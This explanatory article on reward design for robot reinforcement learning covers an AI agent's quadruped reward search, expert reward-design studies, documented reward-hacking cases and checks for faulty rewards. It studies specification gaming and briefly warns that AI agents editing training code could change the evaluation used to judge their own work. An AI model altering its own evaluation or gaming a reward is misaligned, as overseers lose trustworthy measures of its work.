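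On the new terrain, Claude tried heavy penalties, with weights of −10 on body height, −10 on tilt and −0.1 on contact forces. The policy collapsed, with a mean reward of −0.85 and a terrain level of zero, and every run ended with the body hitting the ground. With moderate penalties and four terms that Claude copied from open-source projects to encourage a regular gait, the mean reward rose to 65.6 and the terrain level to 5.87. Strengthening the gait and speed-tracking terms then raised the mean reward to 116.3, with a velocity error of 0.29 and 97% of runs lasting to the time limit.

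The later waves made smaller changes:

| Reward | Mean reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking weights of 7 for speed and 3.5 for turning, gait weight of 1 | 168.4 | 0.270 |
| Gait weight cut to 0.5 | 156.3 | 0.271 |
| Gait weight of 0.5, height and tilt penalties of −10 | 153.0 | 0.266 |
| The same, plus a weight of −6 on uneven air time | 153.4 | **0.263** |
| Tracking weights raised to 8 and 4 | 174.1 | 0.282 |
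| Gait weight cut to 0.25, with the air-time penalty | 151.1 | 0.272 |

Khandelwal and Gupta report that Claude reproduced the best result five times on three graphics cards, and that about 97% of these runs lasted to the time limit. The mean reward and velocity error of the listed repeats match to the last digit, which suggests they used the same random start. If so, the repeats show that the set-up is reproducible but not how much the result would vary with a different start. That variation could easily exceed the gap between 0.266 and 0.263, so the last few improvements may not be real.

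Two further waves found nothing better, and according to the record, the search had reached a local optimum. Claude had mostly varied one weight at a time around its best settings, so a better combination may exist further away. The effect of each weight depended heavily on the others, since both the collapsed policy and the best one were trained with height and tilt penalties of −10. By the time of the best run, Claude had strengthened the tracking terms, and the contact-force penalties it tested were at most a fifth as heavy as before. But stability penalties only slightly heavier, at −12, made training fail again.

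### Ways to keep penalties from ending the learning

A designer whose policy collapses can lower the penalties, as Claude did, or introduce them gradually. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) raises every penalty steadily from zero during training, which makes the result less sensitive to the exact weights. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* increases them as the robots stay up longer.

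Increasing the penalties gradually helps the robot find a good gait, but the final weights still determine which behaviour scores highest. In the earlier example where falling scored best, a gradual increase would help at first, because without penalties walking earns far more than standing. But if the final penalties are too heavy, falling scores highest again once they reach full strength.

*Shape Your Body* (2026) also counts a step's reward as zero whenever the penalties would make it negative, then adds a bonus for staying up. A robot therefore can't gain by falling early. However, if walking and standing would both score below zero, they earn the same reward, and the robot has no reason to prefer walking.

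Other reward terms can cause trouble if they start too early. In a pilot run for *PhySA*, a vision-language model graded a humanoid that was still falling over and gave it scores near zero. The policy learned to sit to raise its scores. *PhySA* fixed this by cutting the weight on these scores to a fifth of its normal value early in training.

### Why reward totals can't be compared

Claude changed the reward formula between runs, so the rise in mean reward from about 7 to 116 cannot be read as a sixteenfold improvement. Suppose a policy earns 0.88 out of 1 on the speed-tracking term before weighting, roughly the level in the quadruped record. It collects 4.4 per step with a weight of 5 and 6.2 with a weight of 7, although the robot moves in exactly the same way. In the table above, the reward with the highest total, 174.1, also has the largest velocity error.

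Even within one run, the total reward can fall while the robot's movement improves if the penalties increase during training. Dividing a term by its weight makes it comparable across rewards, as long as the rest of its formula hasn't changed. The designer can also score every saved policy with one formula that stays the same across training runs.

The better evidence in the quadruped record is the progress on rough terrain and the fall in velocity error from 0.38 in the third wave to 0.263. But velocity errors are only comparable if the commands and the ground stay the same. Survival also needs to be paired with a second measure. Claude tried a more elaborate kind of policy, the hybrid internal model, which survived by standing still, so its terrain level stayed at zero.

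*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) warns that if AI agents can edit all the training code, a change to the reward or the evaluation script can also alter the measurement used to judge that change. The designer should therefore keep the evaluation code separate and fixed.

Sometimes the measurements suggest that the problem lies outside the reward. Menlo, which develops a humanoid called Asimov, found that changing the reward alone did not make its walking policy work on the real robot. The policy became usable only after the team modelled the motors and sensor timing more accurately.

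### How many runs and how many hours

The quadruped record shows roughly how many runs a reward can take, and published training speeds show how long each run might last. Isaac Lab's *Performance Benchmarks* lists 82,000 simulated steps per second for a humanoid on rough ground, using one RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. At that speed, the 98 million steps that Sadikoglu and colleagues use for a trotting quadruped would take 20 minutes. The table shows how long 70 runs would take one after another.

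| Example | One run | 70 runs |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* | 15 minutes | 18 hours |
| Sadikoglu and colleagues' quadruped, at Isaac Lab's speed | 20 minutes | 23 hours |
| Dowdy and Vaz's quadruped | 3 hours | 9 days |
| Yang and colleagues' quadruped, on a laptop | 4 hours | 12 days |

Claude's full runs lasted 2,000 iterations. If each iteration used as many steps as in Sadikoglu and colleagues' set-up, a run would take about 40 minutes at Isaac Lab's speed, and 70 such runs would take about two days. The total could be lower, because many runs ended early. Repeating every run with three random starts would triple the time. A slow simulator would lengthen training even more. *PhySA* trained at about 2,500 steps per second, and at that rate a full run of 98 million steps would take 11 hours.

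Automated searches take a similar amount of time. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, each search trained 40 policies, and 93 searches on two humanoid tasks took about 2,200 hours on H200 data-centre graphics cards. That is about 24 hours per search, or 35 minutes per policy.

The designer's own time is harder to estimate. Li and colleagues say that practitioners often spend "days to weeks" on a new set-up, but this includes building the task and tuning the algorithm. With three-hour runs, a designer who waits for each result can make two or three changes in a working day, so 70 successive changes would take about five or six weeks. With 15-minute runs, watching the videos and deciding what to change may take longer than the training. Running several experiments at once shortens the wait, but only for changes that don't depend on each other's results.

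## How often expert designers get the reward wrong

Booth and colleagues ran the main controlled study of trial-and-error reward design. It combines a survey, a large set of training runs and an experiment in which 30 people with reinforcement learning experience each spent an hour designing a reward.

The survey covered practitioners at two large companies and two American universities who had designed a reward in the past year. Of the 24 who completed it, 22 (92%) had used trial and error for their latest reward, and half had worked on a robotics task. Fifteen had drawn on a reward someone else had written. Eighteen judged their rewards by watching the trained agent, and seven had caught an agent exploiting a loophole. More often, the agent's behaviour had stopped improving at a disappointing level. In response, thirteen changed the reward, eleven changed the learning algorithm or its settings,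 and some did both. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) still describes trial and error as common among experts.

### The Hungry Thirsty gridworld

For their experiments, Booth and colleagues adapted a grid with food and water from Singh and colleagues. The agent can't eat while thirsty, and the task metric counts the steps on which it is not hungry. In the adapted version, a run lasts 200 steps and walls block some moves. Eating stops hunger for one step, and thirst returns with a probability of 10% at each step.

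A reward in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | a | b |
| **Not hungry** | c | d |

Booth and colleagues write the reward function as [a, b, c, d]. The task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry.

### Good rewards under one setting and bad under another

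Booth and colleagues tried values between −1 and 1 for each number and removed rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents with each reward, using Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each state. They then ranked the rewards by the total time the agents were not hungry during training, changed one setting of the algorithm, and ranked all the rewards again.

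Kendall's correlation, written τ (tau), measures how well two such rankings agree. Take every possible pair of items and check whether both rankings put the same one first. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Booth and colleagues use a variant that corrects for ties.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a self-driving car that can finish its trip, stay parked, crash, or take a gamble with a 90% chance of finishing and a 10% chance of crashing. With rewards of 10 for finishing, 0 for parking and −50 for crashing, the gamble is worth 4 on average, so it ranks above parking. A person would probably rather stay parked. The reward's ranking and the person's ranking disagree on only this pair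 out of six, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The rankings in Hungry Thirsty agreed far less:

| Settings compared | Rewards | τ | Pairs in the same order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
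| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| Four other pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 | 46–50% |

The algorithms PPO, A2C and DDQN use neural networks and take longer to train, so Booth and colleagues tested them on only 107 rewards, too few to rule out a weak correlation.

For some rewards, the results depended heavily on the discount factor. With [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents went without hunger for an average of 47 steps per run at a discount factor of 0.8, but only 6 at 0.99. These averages come from 1,000 repetitions, so they are not due to chance in the original ten.

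Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data but fails on new data. Let M(r, D) be the average task metric after training with reward r under a range of conditions D, which covers the algorithm, its settings and the environment. A reward r₁ is overfit to a narrower set of conditions D₁ if some other reward r₂ satisfies

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

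In other words, r₁ wins under the conditions the designer tried and loses over the wider range.

The correlations are low partly because changing the discount factor can change which behaviour scores best, regardless of how well the algorithm learns. For example, the reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] works well at a discount factor of 0.99 and badly at 0.5. It penalises hunger slightly more when the agent is not thirsty, so drinking has an immediate cost. At 0.5, food five steps away counts for only 3% of its value, and the best-scoring policy is to stay thirsty. The learning rate, which sets how far each new experience moves the algorithm's estimates, can't change which policy scores best. The τ of 0.11 between learning rates is therefore better evidence that rewards suit particular algorithms. Ten runs per reward also give a noisy ranking, which pulls τ towards zero.

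One result is more encouraging. The best reward at a discount factor of 0.99, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], did about as well as the winner at 0.5 and better than the winner at 0.8 when Booth and colleagues retested it. This reward is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. Because every run lasts 200 steps, it ranks all policies exactly as the task metric does, at least without discounting. It was less successful at the higher learning rate, with 27 steps per run against 38 for the best reward there. So some rewards do work under many settings, but a designer can't identify them by testing under only one.

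Selecting the best result from many noisy runs also tends to overstate how good that result is. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used an evolutionary search to choose rewards for gridworld tasks, training each candidate with three random starts per task. The three finalists scored 0.68 to 0.71 out of 1, but only 0.50 to 0.60 with new random starts. A designer who tries seventy rewards and keeps the best should expect some of that reward's lead to disappear too.

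### Thirty experts, one hour each

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people from four American universities to train the best agent they could. All had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings in a notebook that plotted the true task metric during training. The first 12 participants struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the rest used a four-by-four grid.

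To check the submitted rewards, Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each one and compared its task score with the best possible. This separates faulty rewards from bad luck in training. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when the two were as far apart as possible. The other 16 participants had set the reward's four numbers so that the best-scoring behaviour was not the one they wanted.

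Nearly all participants (97%) added shaping, although all the available algorithms could learn from the task metric alone. They had some reason to, since the ten whose agents had the highest total scores over training earned a $10 bonus, which rewarded faster learning. But among the 107 rewards tested with neural networks, the plain task metric ranked first for both PPO and A2C.

Participants tried about four rewards each, and many discarded a better one than they submitted. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on all of these rewards, using three algorithms at standard settings. They counted a participant as having overfit if an earlier reward clearly outperformed the final one under at least one algorithm, and 15 of 22 participants (68%) had. P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave about 28 steps without hunger per run under DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which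 gave 0.2.

The 68% is probably too high an estimate of how often this matters. A "clear" win meant a gap of just four steps per 200-step run, averaged over ten repetitions, and a participant's discarded rewards could achieve it with any of the three algorithms. When Booth and colleagues instead averaged over the algorithms, the share fell to 11 of 24 (46%). The bonus also depended on the participant's own algorithm, so participants had no reason to look for a reward that worked with other algorithms.

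Overfitting a reward to one algorithm may not bother someone who needs only one good policy from that algorithm. It matters more when they upgrade the algorithm or publish the reward for others to copy. It also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because one can outperform the others only because its developers tuned the reward for it.

### How drinking forever came out best

Participant P25 assigned a reward of 1.0 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, as the best state, and −1.0 to being both, as the worst. P25 considered not being thirsty better than not being hungry, so being only hungry got 0.3 and being only thirsty got −0.35. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number seems reasonable.

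In the hardest four-by-four layout, food is nine steps from water. An agent that keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, and receives a reward of 0.3 per step. An agent that sets out for the food has a 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, probability of arriving before it becomes thirsty. Otherwise it can't eat, and loses 1 per step as it walks back to the water.

Even the successful trips don't pay. On average, one goes like this:

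| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 2.7 |
| Eating until thirst returns | 9 | 9.0 |
| The step on which thirst returns | 1 | −0.35 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −9.0 |
| **Total** | **28** | **2.35** |

Staying at the water for the same 28 steps earns 8.4. If a trip fails because the agent becomes thirsty on the fifth step, it has collected 1.2 and then loses about 6 by the time it gets back. Drinking for those ten steps would have earned 3.

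P25 had graded each state by how good it looked, but the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over a run. A mildly good state that the agent can occupy for 200 steps adds more to that sum than an excellent one that it reaches occasionally and with penalties. In the earlier example of falling over, the standing robot accumulated its small bonus for staying upright in the same way.

Lowering the 0.3 to zero isn't enough to fix the reward, because the average successful trip then totals −0.35, while staying at the water totals 0. Once failed trips are counted too, the number would have to drop to roughly −0.3 before eating became worthwhile. That threshold depends on the distance to the food and the chance of thirst, neither of which is part of judging how pleasant a state is. A reward can therefore pass in an easy layout and fail in a hard one. With three steps between food and water, P25's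 original reward gives almost the same total for eating as for drinking forever.

The transcripts suggest that P25's reasoning was typical. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants graded states in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that the agent might visit some states more often than others. P23 saw the problem and warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water "instead of searching for food". But the reward P23 submitted, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], gave 0.5 for that state and failed when food and water were far apart.

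P25 rewarded drinking as if it were an end in itself, but drinking matters in this world only because it allows the agent to eat. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies when this confusion does the most damage, and notes that many hand-written rewards contain it. Language models make a similar mistake when they design rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes "reward flooding", in which small rewards at every step, such as 0.02 for each forward move, add up until they outweigh the reward for finishing the task.

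### Later tests with other practitioners

Two follow-up studies, each with 11 practitioners, also found that people struggle to judge a reward by reading it. In the 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues showed participants pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty, taken or adapted from the original study. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. When they saw a score for how well each reward agreed with a ranking of example runs, they were right 93% of the time.

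*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a harder task, Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. Participants watched pairs of video clips, saw which clip in each pair an expert preferred, and then set eight weights. Five participants worked without the agreement score and adjusted their weights about 50 times on average. Four of them wrote rewards whose agents never landed on the pad, while the fifth's agents landed there 99% of the time. One of the four had given crashing a positive weight, and another had penalised moving closer to the pad. Agents trained on the rewards of the six participants who had the score landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, but one of these participants also wrote a reward whose agents never did.

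These studies support the original finding but don't replicate it exactly. Participants in both had to judge rewards without training an agent, which made their task harder than the one in Booth and colleagues' experiment. Five people are also too few to estimate a failure rate.

### How far this applies to robots

The figure of 53% invalid rewards comes from one toy world, and with 30 participants the true rate for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%. All but one were students. They had an hour, whereas a robot designer may have weeks and can start from a published reward that already works. The validity test was also strict, because a reward had to give the best possible behaviour in every layout, although participants saw only one random layout each time they trained an agent.

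Other features of the experiment made the task easier than robot work. Participants had four numbers to set instead of fourteen or nineteen terms. They could also see an exact task metric while the agent trained, and nobody has one for a natural gait. It would be hard to argue that robot designers are immune to adding up rewards incorrectly, although the experiment doesn't show that half of all robot rewards are faulty.

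An earlier controlled study, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), did use a robot arm. People tuned four weights that controlled how close the arm came to a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. They worked faster and got better behaviour when they wrote a separate reward for each environment instead of one reward for all of them. This is consistent with the gap between the easy and hard layouts in Hungry Thirsty, and both results support inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants.

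In robotics, too, the best reward depends on the algorithm. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, found that the best reward weights for Lunar Lander depended on settings such as the learning rate, and that the best settings depended on the weights. Tuning both together significantly improved results on two harder tasks, a walking humanoid and a robot arm wiping a table. In *The Open Ant* (2026), Soft Actor-Critic learned poorly on a real walking robot until the researchers multiplied the whole reward by a larger constant. Scaling the reward doesn't change which behaviour earns the most, but Soft Actor-Critic also gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions, which can outweigh small rewards.

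Published robot rewards also contain errors. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, includes rewards for walking and crawling. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the available reward on these tasks, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two simple hand-written controllers, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, earned comparable rewards. On a simulated care task, a policy that scored well for scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

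## Recognising a faulty reward before and after training

Testing two hand-written controllers was enough to reveal the fault in the HumanoidBench rewards, without training a policy. Many useful checks work the same way. The designer picks a behaviour, works out the reward it would earn, and decides whether that total is sensible. It helps to know the common faults first.

### Four sources of trouble

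*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) sorts reward hacking into six categories, several of which describe the behaviour rather than its cause. The cause matters more to a designer who has to repair the fault. Most documented failures come from a term missing from the reward, a reward that the robot can get without doing the task, an error in the simulator or a faulty sensor.

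A reward can fail because it lacks a term. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites a simulated game of hide-and-seek whose reward had no penalty for leaving the play area, so the hiders learned to run away from the seekers forever. A term can also be present but too weak. *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) describes a robot inspired by TARS, the slab-shaped machine in the film *Interstellar*, that had to learn to roll. When the reward for rotation speed outweighed the others, the robot rocked in place. When the reward for heading dominated, it hopped like a frog. No choice of weights alone produced proper rolling, and the robot managed it only after the researchers locked its outer joints at 90 degrees.

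An agent can sometimes earn a high reward without doing the intended task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet scored 20% more than human players on average. OpenAI had assumed that the score reflected racing ability, and judged by score alone, the agent looked excellent.

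In the best-known robot example, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*). Their final reward gave 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 centimetres and 1 for stacking it. An earlier version measured the lift by the height of the brick's bottom face, so the arm could earn the reward by flipping the brick over, as Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming*. In another failed version, the arm kept holding the brick, because letting go stopped the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

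Simulated robots and creatures can earn reward by exploiting errors in the simulator. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that had to swim. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), his simulator used a simple method of calculating motion that worked well for typical movements, and the creatures evolved ways of swimming that exploited its errors. After Sims fixed the errors, they evolved strokes that obeyed the laws of physics. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Designers now sometimes plan for such behaviour, and the reward in *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) includes two penalties meant to stop a humanoid from exploiting the simulator's physics.

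In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) gave two simulated legged robots rewards that imitate sensor faults. The four-legged Ant earns reward for forward speed, plus a bonus of ten times its total contact force when its speed exceeds 3.5 and that force exceeds 400, in the simulator's units. The bonus imitates hard footfalls that overload an accelerometer and make the robot seem faster than it is. It is worth at least 4,000 per step, compared with about 3.5 for the speed itself. The other robot, HalfCheetah, gets a bonus of at least 230 per step for running fast with its front end near the ground, where a downward-facing optical sensor would overestimate speed.

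TD3, a standard learning algorithm, pursued the bonus on both robots. On Ant, its final true performance was lower than that of a policy trained without the bonus, possibly because gaits with such hard impacts are unstable. These faults are easy to spot in a log because the bonuses are enormous, whereas a real faulty sensor would probably inflate the speed reading only modestly.

The four causes leave different traces:

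| Cause | In the logs | On video |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or weak term | Return rises while a separate task metric stays flat | Usually obvious, such as rocking in place |
| Reward that pays without the task | High return with a success rate near zero | Obvious if the camera shows the whole task |
| Simulator error | Speeds or forces that the motors could not produce, sometimes with a good task metric | Sliding, twitching or objects flying off |
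| Corrupted sensor | A jump in reward per step, and readings that disagree with the simulator's exact values | Perhaps only rougher movement |

A missing term is hard to diagnose from the reward curves because it has no curve of its own. A simulator error can distort the task metric as well as the reward, since the same simulator calculates how far the robot travelled.

### When better training makes behaviour worse

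Pan and colleagues ran an early systematic study of how reward hacking depends on the strength of the learner. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated environments, trained policies on each proxy and scored them with the true reward. They mainly varied the number of parameters in the neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

| Environment | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
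|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic with some automated cars | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Social-distancing rules during COVID-19 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin doses for a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, automated cars join a busy highway from a ramp. The true reward depends on average journey time, but the proxy reward uses average speed. Policies with small networks let the cars merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because most vehicles were already on the highway, but it left the people on the ramp stuck. The switch happened abruptly at a certain network size, so it was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

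Other kinds of capability had similar effects. When the traffic policy could control acceleration more finely, it earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. With a Riverraid proxy that penalised jerky movement too lightly, the true reward rose at first, then fell as training continued. In most cases, the proxy and the true reward remained strongly correlated even in policies that hacked the proxy.

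Four of the nine proxy rewards did no harm in the network-size comparison, and whether some of the other five failed depends on what one takes as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues judged this worse because they used the expected cost of treatment as the true reward. Many patients would disagree, which makes this result less convincing than the traffic results.

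In later work on how reward hacking starts and how to stop it, Opryshko and colleagues also gave a simulated arm a hidden 50-point bonus for keeping its tip in one small region for 15 steps. When trained with TD3, the arm typically found the bonus only if its real target happened to fall inside that region. An exploit like this can stay hidden through many successful runs before it dominates the arm's behaviour.

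Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising a policy for deviating from a trusted one. In four gridworlds, with ten random starts in each, Opryshko and colleagues checked whether any penalty strength would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both the trusted policy and the reward-hacking policy. No strength worked in one gridworld, and in the other three, whether any worked depended on how they converted the learned values into a policy.

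MCVL screens the robot's experiences during training. It first learns to predict the reward from data in which the exploit is absent or very rare. For the simulated robots, this data came from random movements. When a new experience's reward differs from the prediction, MCVL trains two copies of the policy, one with that experience and one without. It scores both using the reward it has learned so far and discards the experience if including it leads to a lower score. On all three simulated robots, MCVL performed about as well as training on the true reward, but training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

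A simpler approach also did well. Opryshko and colleagues stopped updating the reward predictor after the random movements and trained on its predictions alone. This matched training on the true reward in five of seven tasks, including all three robot tasks. Either method could miss the looping boat, because hitting targets earns points from the start and the predictor would learn to value it.

A reward can pass its checks with a small network or a short training run and fail with a stronger learner, so the checks on behaviour are worth repeating after any increase in network size or training time.

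### Comparing two outcomes before training

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first four indicates a fault:

- shaping that can change which policy is best
- a ranking of behaviours that people would reject
- too much tolerance of risk
- loopholes that show up in trained behaviour

The other four are warning signs: missing outcomes, outcomes that the reward counts twice, a reward tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem. For example, a reward with separate penalties for collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice.

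The ranking check needs only two outcomes and some arithmetic. One car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and another stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. In his lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox works through a reward of 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. Four steps followed by a crash earn 3, while staying parked earns 0, so the reward ranks the crash higher.

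Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. Nine of the ten gave enough information to compare the reward for crashing with the reward for staying parked, and in seven of those nine, crashing scored higher. One of the seven gives up to 1 point per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed offset a crash.

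The other checks also turned up problems. At least 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. All eight research teams that described their design process used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers examined in detail fully specified its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run.

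### Finding how much risk a reward accepts

The two rewards that ranked the parked car higher could still be too tolerant of crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues look for the probability of success p at which setting out earns the same on average as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the return of each outcome. In the earlier driving example, finishing earned 10, parking 0 and crashing −50. The two sides are equal when p is 50/60, or about 83%, so this reward favours driving when fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash.

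One of the two published rewards pays 1 for getting across an intersection and subtracts 10 for a collision. If we ignore its small charge for each time step, p is 10/11, which means ten successful crossings for every crash. Knox and colleagues convert such figures into distance by counting each crash as half a trip:

kilometres per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful trip

For a crossing 50 metres long, this gives about one crash every half a kilometre. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver.

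These results do not show that policies trained on the rewards drove that badly. A policy that never crashes may earn the most even under a lenient reward. The leniency matters when the best policy that training can find still crashes sometimes, as is likely on real roads. One of the nine papers used a racing video game, where crashes are harmless.

The same check can show how much risk of falling a walking reward allows. In the earlier example with all penalties halved, walking for 1,000 steps earned 461 and standing earned 8.3. A robot that walks for 500 steps and then falls earns about 230, far more than one that stands still. Even with a penalty of 200 for the fall, it earns about 30. If the designer wants walking to score higher than standing only when the robot completes at least 99% of its runs, and failed runs end halfway, the penalty for a fall has to be about 45,000.

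With a penalty that large, a robot that still falls constantly does best by standing still and may never learn to walk. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a good initial policy or raising the penalty gradually, as with other heavy penalties. Knox also warns that training software may clip extreme rewards. If it limits every reward to between −1 and 1, a penalty of 45,000 becomes a penalty of 1.

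### Scoring a reward against a human ranking

Comparing more than two outcomes by hand soon becomes tedious. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from the 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues, gives a single score for how well a reward's ranking of outcomes matches a person's. It is the agreement score that participants saw in the two follow-up studies described earlier.

A person compares pairs of recorded runs, and a program computes each run's return under the proposed reward. The coefficient is Kendall's correlation between the person's preferences and those implied by the returns. In the earlier driving example, the person ranked finishing first, then staying parked, then a gamble with a 10% chance of a crash, then crashing. The returns put parking and the gamble in the opposite order, which is one pair out of six, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

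The full formula also handles ties:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. Ties can reveal that the reward is missing a term. If the reward gave 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, parking and crashing would both get 0. The reward's ranking would agree with the person's on four pairs, disagree on one and tie on one, giving a coefficient of 3/√30, or about 0.55.

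If all the runs begin from the same distribution of starting states, two harmless changes to the reward leave the coefficient unchanged: adding a true potential and multiplying by a positive constant.

In the 2025 study, the score improved participants' choices and reduced their average rating of mental workload from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. Participants also took about half as long with the score, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the timing excluded the work of ranking the runs. The ranking came from the task metric, so it was as accurate as a perfect expert's. A designer judging gaits by eye would rank them less reliably. Three participants chose correctly every time without any help.

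People still have to tune the reward when they can see the score. In the 2026 Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, participants who saw the score adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't. The expert had also judged 148 pairs of clips beforehand. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also developed Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the coefficient that a program can maximise by adjusting the reward.

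Even a perfect score covers only the runs that the person compared. In the driving example, lowering the reward for a crash to −100 makes the gamble worth −1, so all six pairs agree and the coefficient rises to 1. But a gamble with a 5% chance of crashing is still worth 4.5, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. The coefficient also gives every pair equal weight, although confusing a crash with a safe stop matters more than confusing two mediocre gaits.

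Muslimani and colleagues recommend varied runs, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, the score from 12 runs closely tracked the score from 1,200. That environment is tiny, and a legged robot has many more ways to move, so 12 runs could easily miss the behaviour the robot eventually learns in training.

### Checking the trained policy

After training, the designer can see what behaviour the reward produced. A sensible order is to check the task metric, watch some rollouts and then test the policy under different conditions.

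Knox recommends writing a reward for the task alone, adding any shaping separately and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the task return stays flat, the shaping is probably at fault. Many driving papers made this comparison difficult. Of the eight papers examined in detail that used shaping, none separated it from the task reward, and only three reported the return. A reader who saw frequent collisions couldn't tell whether the reward encouraged them or the algorithm had learned badly. A task metric can also miss bad behaviour. For example, a metric that checks only where a package ends up would give a good score to a humanoid that throws it there.

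Videos reveal many of these faults, but a few clips can miss a rare one. If a policy does something dangerous in one run out of 100, ten random rollouts have a 90% chance of showing nothing wrong. Seeing it with 95% probability takes about 300 rollouts, so the designer needs automatic measurements to decide which ones to watch. The camera's position can also hide a fault. Krakovna and colleagues describe a gripper that fooled human judges by hovering between the camera and the object. Even a clear view won't show excessive motor torque or an inflated speed reading.

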